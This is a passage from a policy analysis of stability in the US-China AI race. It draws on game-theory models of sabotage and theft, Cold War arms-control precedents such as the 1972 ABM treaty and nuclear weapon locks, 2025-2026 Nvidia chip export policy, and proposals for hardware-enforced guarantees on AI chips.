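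A close rival may also fall further behind. In the earlier example of a tenfold speed-up, a six-month gap grew to 60 months of ordinary progress before the laggard automated its own research. A state that relies on closeness for its safety therefore needs to be able to speed up when the leader does or slow the leader down.

### When the laggard can attack

In most of these models the laggard can speed up or accept defeat, but it cannot attack, steal or sabotage. Adding sabotage changes the effect of a longer lead. Suppose that the laggard in the model of Armstrong and colleagues can also sabotage the leader's project, and that doing so gives the laggard a net payoff of 0.3.

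| Lead | Laggard's enmity | Leader's safety | Laggard's payoff if it lets the leader win | Does it sabotage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | No |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Yes |

If enmity stays the same, doubling the lead makes sabotage less attractive, because a careful leader is less likely to cause a disaster that also harms the laggard. But if the longer lead also makes the laggard much more afraid of losing, sabotage becomes more attractive than before. Extending the lead is therefore safest when it comes with convincing limits on how the leader would use it, but the commitment problem makes such limits hard to provide.

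*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026, RAND) models the contest between the United States and China as a series of games. When each side can sabotage the other, both do so in equilibrium, and adding the option of preemptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable. On this view, models that allow only racing and pausing make the race look more peaceful than it would be.

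Theft has a different effect because a laggard that can steal the leader's model weights, or distil its models, does not have to cut its own precautions to catch up. This could make the laggard more careful while it waits. But it may also make a lead worth much less than its length suggests. A leader that paused for six months, believing it had an eight-month lead, could find that its rival already had the same model but had done none of the safety work needed to build on it.

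Formulas can't predict how frightened a real government would become, so RAND researchers have also used games with human players. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces one called Breakwater, for studying when competitors in the AI race might use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other down, how their beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect the risks they take, and what makes the contest more or less stable. RAND describes its takeaways from the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses, so the game is not yet evidence that either a wide or a narrow gap is safer.

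In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger says that governments behave unpredictably because the contest is about expectations, which leaves room for misunderstanding and self-created fears. Contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues disagree about when the danger is greatest. Some worry most about the ambiguous period before AGI arrives, which suggests getting through it quickly, and Sarah Kreps holds that faster development could improve stability. Miles Brundage thinks that unrestrained competition risks disaster. If Kreps is right, using a long lead to pause would prolong the period in which a frightened laggard might attack.

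## Narrowing an advantage on purpose

A leader that fears its rival's reaction to a growing gap can give away some of its advantage. Between 1962 and 1986, American officials tried this with the Soviet Union in four ways. Each time, they could argue that a more secure Soviet Union would also make Americans safer.

Suppose a state with superior forces could cut its losses in a nuclear war from 100 to 60 by striking its rival's missiles first. The rival knows this and keeps its missiles ready to launch at the first alarm, which raises the chance of war from 1 percent a year to 2 percent. The superior state's expected loss is then 1.2 a year (2 percent of 60). If it gave up the advantage and the rival relaxed, its expected loss would be 1 (1 percent of 100). In this example, the superior state gains by making its rival more secure whenever its advantage pushes the yearly chance of war above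 about 1.7 percent. Nobody can measure such chances, so officials had to guess.

### Four offers to Moscow

In December 1962, weeks after the Cuban missile crisis, the *Saturday Evening Post* published Stewart Alsop's interview with McNamara, who said the balance of terror might be more stable once both sides had a sure second-strike capability. Soviet missiles at the time were few and exposed, so he was welcoming an improvement in the enemy's position. But the United States gave Moscow no help in achieving it, and kept adding Minuteman missiles and trailing Soviet submarines. The Soviet Union put its missiles in silos and sent better submarines to sea, as it would almost certainly have done anyway. The silos protected the missiles without limiting how they could later be used, and by the mid-1970s some of the missiles in them carried several accurate warheads and could threaten American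 silos, which was the danger behind Nitze's scenario.

The same year, Kennedy ordered electronic locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that nobody could arm one without the right code. In December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the idea but not the circuits in a speech at the University of Michigan, partly so that Moscow would hear of it. Such a lock stops a frightened or rebellious officer from starting a war, and a war started by a Soviet officer would have killed Americans too. It doesn't help a force survive an attack or carry one out. The Soviet Union later fitted its own locks, though it is unclear how much the speech contributed. Installing locks doesn't ensure that they are used. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and one of the critics of Lieber and Press, claimed that Strategic Air Command had kept its Minuteman codes set to eight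 zeros for years so that they would not delay a launch. The Air Force disputed this.

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of May 1972, each superpower gave up most of its defence against the other's missiles. The treaty allowed two sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. So few interceptors could not stop an attack by thousands of warheads, so each side could count on being able to retaliate. The Soviet Union already had interceptors around Moscow, but it had reason to fear what American engineers would build next, so the United States probably gave up more in future defences than in existing weapons.

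McNamara had expected limits on defence to slow the growth of offensive forces. That mostly did not happen, because both countries kept putting more warheads on each missile. But neither built a nationwide defence, and each could check on the other from space. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk whose location broke the treaty, and the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989. The United States withdrew from it in 2002. In 2018 Putin presented new nuclear weapons, including a glider meant to evade interceptors, and blamed the American withdrawal for them. He had an interest in blaming Washington, but his explanation fits McNamara's argument.

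In October 1986 Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik and discussed eliminating all ballistic missiles within ten years, and perhaps all nuclear weapons. Reagan also wanted to keep developing the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against missiles, and he offered to share it. According to the official notes of the meeting, Gorbachev answered that he could not take the offer seriously because the United States would not share oil-drilling equipment, machine tools or even milk factories.

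Gorbachev had good reasons to doubt Reagan's promise to share the missile shield. The United States would have had the shield first, and until it shared the technology, it could have struck Soviet missiles and relied on the shield to stop the few that survived. Reagan compared the shield to gas masks, which countries had kept after banning poison gas, but a gas mask does not make it safer to attack first. The promise was also for the following decade, and Reagan had little more than two years left in office. Even some of his own advisers thought the offer unrealistic. The summit broke up over Gorbachev's demand that the United States confine its research on the shield to the laboratory. In 1987 he dropped this demand as a condition for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which the two leaders signed that December. The United States never built the shield.

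Disclosing the locks helped the Soviet Union avoid accidents, and the 1972 treaty helped it keep its ability to retaliate. The United States lost little by either. Reagan's shield would have added to the offensive power of whoever held it. The cases therefore support sharing that prevents accidents or secures a rival's ability to retaliate, and count against sharing that adds offensive power. They also required different amounts of trust. Soviet engineers could build their own locks, and Soviet satellites could look for American radars, but Gorbachev would have had to trust a future president to share the shield. Four cases involving the same two countries are thin evidence, and Soviet forces became survivable mainly through Soviet effort.

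### What a leader in AI could share

An AI leader has more to give away than a nuclear one, but its options are harder to sort.

| What the leader shares | Closest nuclear case | Does it protect the laggard? | Does it add offensive power? | Can the leader take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests and methods | Electronic locks | From accidents | Sometimes | No |
| Chips | None | Partly, by narrowing the gap | Yes | Not those already delivered |
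| Published model weights | None | Partly, until the next model | Yes, for everyone | No |
| Assurances about nuclear forces | The 1972 treaty | Yes, if kept | No | Yes, by breaking them |

The nuclear distinction between weapons for retaliation and weapons for a first strike does not fit chips and model weights well. Submarine missiles of the 1960s were too inaccurate to destroy silos, so they were useful mainly for retaliation. A country can use a data centre to search its own power grid for weaknesses to repair, or a rival's for weaknesses to attack, and outsiders cannot easily tell which it is doing. Giving a laggard chips or weights also brings it closer to the leader, and whether that makes a race safer is disputed. Criminals and every other state can also get published weights, whereas chips at least have a known buyer.

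Safety methods seem similar to the locks on nuclear weapons, and the leader has a selfish reason to share them, because a rival that loses control of its AI endangers everyone. But the line between safety and capability is blurred. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers began partly as research on keeping AI under control, and it became one of the methods that made chatbots useful enough to sell. Better ways of getting a model to follow instructions would be as useful to a military as to safety researchers. Tests are easier to separate from capability, since testing whether a model will help make a biological weapon does not make the model stronger. Even so, a good enough test could guide someone who wanted to build that ability.

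Suppose a laggard has a 20 percent chance of reaching superintelligence first and, if it does, a 15 percent chance of losing control of it. The leader would lose 100 units from such a disaster and 40 from a safe win by the laggard, so its expected loss is 9.8 (20 percent of the sum of 15 and 34). The leader then shares a method that cuts the chance of losing control to 5 percent. If the method doesn't help the laggard win, the expected loss falls to 8.6. If it also raises the laggard's chance of winning to 25 percent, the expected loss rises to about 10.8. The break-even chance of winning is a little under 23 percent. If the leader would lose only 10 from the laggard's safe win, sharing reduces its expected loss even at 25 percent. A leader that mainly fears losing should therefore share only what barely speeds up its rival, while a leader that mainly fears accidents can share much more.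 The example leaves out the leader's own risk of losing control.

A laggard may also use safer methods to go further. If a method cuts the risk of each step from 10 percent to 5, but the laggard then takes three steps instead of one, its total risk rises from 10 percent to about 14. The locks had a similar side effect, since a government that trusts them can keep more weapons ready to fire.

### Selling chips to the laggard

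The United States has tried narrowing the gap by loosening its limits on chip sales, though its aim was not to reassure China. It began restricting exports of advanced AI chips in 2022. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, and a January 2026 rule replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions: sales to China could not exceed half the number of chips shipped to American customers or reduce the supply available to them, and independent US laboratories had to test the chips. By November 2026 the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's best chip.

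These conditions limited how far the sales could narrow the gap. If China's stock of AI computing power is 1 unit, the American stock is about 16. If American firms add 2 units of H200s and 8 of newer chips while China buys the permitted 1 unit of H200s, the totals become 26 and 2, and the American advantage falls from 16 times to 13 times. On the crude assumption that a year of progress takes four times the computing power, this shortens the American lead by about two months. The benefit to China would be larger if it put the chips into one project, or if American firms bought fewer of the newer ones.

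Neither side of the American debate over selling AI chips to China defends its position mainly in terms of stability. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, argues that sales keep China dependent on American technology and that a ban would push it to build its own. Dario Amodei of Anthropic opposes sales because he thinks they would help China's chip industry, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Huang and Anthropic each have a commercial interest in the policy they favor.

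So far China has been a reluctant buyer. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, including some that the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military (The Straits Times, *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*, 2026). Yet in July an American official told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Beijing restricted imports to encourage the use of Chinese processors. According to Financial Express, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of this generation of chips to China in the quarter ending in October, then said in November that it had stopped shipping them. Financial Express also reported that about 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong at the time, awaiting permission to enter the mainland.

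Beijing's restrictions are evidence against Huang's prediction that sales would keep China dependent, because China kept promoting its own chips even when American ones were available. They also show that a country that is behind may refuse help that leaves it relying on its rival. They do not show that refusing to sell would have slowed China, which still got some of the chips.

By December the policy was moving the other way. A rule of 16 November limited chip sales to foreign data centres that planned to rent computing power to Chinese companies. On 20 November Trump said he wanted China to get only older chips and could accept it getting none, though he added that China would then make its own. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought no further restrictions were necessary, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Meanwhile,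 congressional committees were questioning the earlier approvals. A Chinese firm planning in 2026 could not have known which chips it could buy a year later, so the sales could hardly have reassured it.

### Promises enforced by hardware

The closest AI equivalent of the 1972 treaty would be a promise not to use AI to undermine a rival's nuclear forces. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines whether hardware could make such promises credible. It proposes adding to each AI chip a secure processor that can prove what the chip has done and, in stronger versions, block forbidden computations.

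Aarne and Petrie use the term "sovereignty guarantee" for a promise not to threaten another state's security. Missile defences are large and slow to build, so a treaty could restrict them even without new hardware. Unforeseen technology, such as a new way of finding submarines, is harder to restrict because ruling it out would mean monitoring a country's whole research effort. Aarne and Petrie think this monitoring might become possible if AI systems running on the special chips did most of the research, but they admit that it would be very intrusive.

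The alternative is a balance-of-power guarantee, which would keep any state from getting too far ahead. States could cap the computing power used to train a model, give each other a veto over new training runs, or share access to the best models. With the special hardware, sharing access is more interesting than publishing weights. The laggard could run the leader's model privately on its own machines, and the leader could not withdraw it, but the laggard could not copy the weights or remove the safeguards. This would answer part of Gorbachev's objection, because the laggard would already have the model instead of a promise, though the leader would not be obliged to share the next one.

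Aarne and Petrie expect the two sides to want different guarantees. The leader would prefer a sovereignty guarantee, which lets it keep most of its lead. The laggard would face the commitment problem that Fearon described. If the leader had a 90 percent chance of keeping its word each year, it would have only about a 35 percent chance of keeping it for ten years. The laggard therefore has a reason to demand a balance-of-power guarantee early, while it can still bargain. But a leader that doubts the dominance doctrine has little reason to concede so much, and one that believes in the doctrine will want to win.

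Both sides would also have to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest inspecting one finished device in a thousand, along with several other checks. If an attacker slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, this sampling would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one. The chance falls below 10 percent with 100 altered devices and to 0.1 percent with one. Sampling is therefore useful against secretly training a large model, which would take many altered devices, but much less useful against stealing a shared model, which might take only one.

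Governments have previously suspected foreign technology of containing hidden controls. In 2007 the *New York Times* reported that Pakistan, which was accepting American help to guard its nuclear weapons, feared that American devices inside its warheads might contain a hidden "kill switch". In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shutdown features in the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chip had such features. A processor that can block forbidden work would in effect have a shutdown feature built in openly.

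Aarne and Petrie propose putting two processors in each device, one from each bloc, and having the device lock itself if their outputs differ. Neither side could then cheat alone, but a processor built to disagree on command would itself be a kill switch. Designing the hardware jointly might avoid this, but it would take years of cooperation between governments that are only beginning to talk.

### The American-Chinese dialogue

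The United States and China held a single round of AI talks in Geneva in 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new round. Former American officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that such talks would help Washington understand China's progress and weaknesses. That understanding would reduce the risk of misjudging a rival's project, but the prospect of exposing its weaknesses also gives Beijing a reason to say little.

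China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of trade negotiations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compared the channel to the nuclear hotline. The American text called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text simply said AI. In November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. This would resemble the disclosure of the electronic locks, because it would share a way to prevent accidents without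 handing over a model.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, and Bessent later said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. No written statement after the talks contained this agreement (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Neither government has said how anyone would check it. At a press conference the next day, Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, without giving details (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). He also said, "Whoever wins SI wins" (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)).

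As of early December 2026, the two governments had announced no limit on AI development and no assurance that AI would not threaten nuclear forces. The closest they had come was in Shenzhen, where the American, Chinese and Russian leaders declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. Trump and Xi expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami. Their trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027, and because the AI dialogue had begun within the trade talks, a new trade dispute could interrupt both sets of talks.
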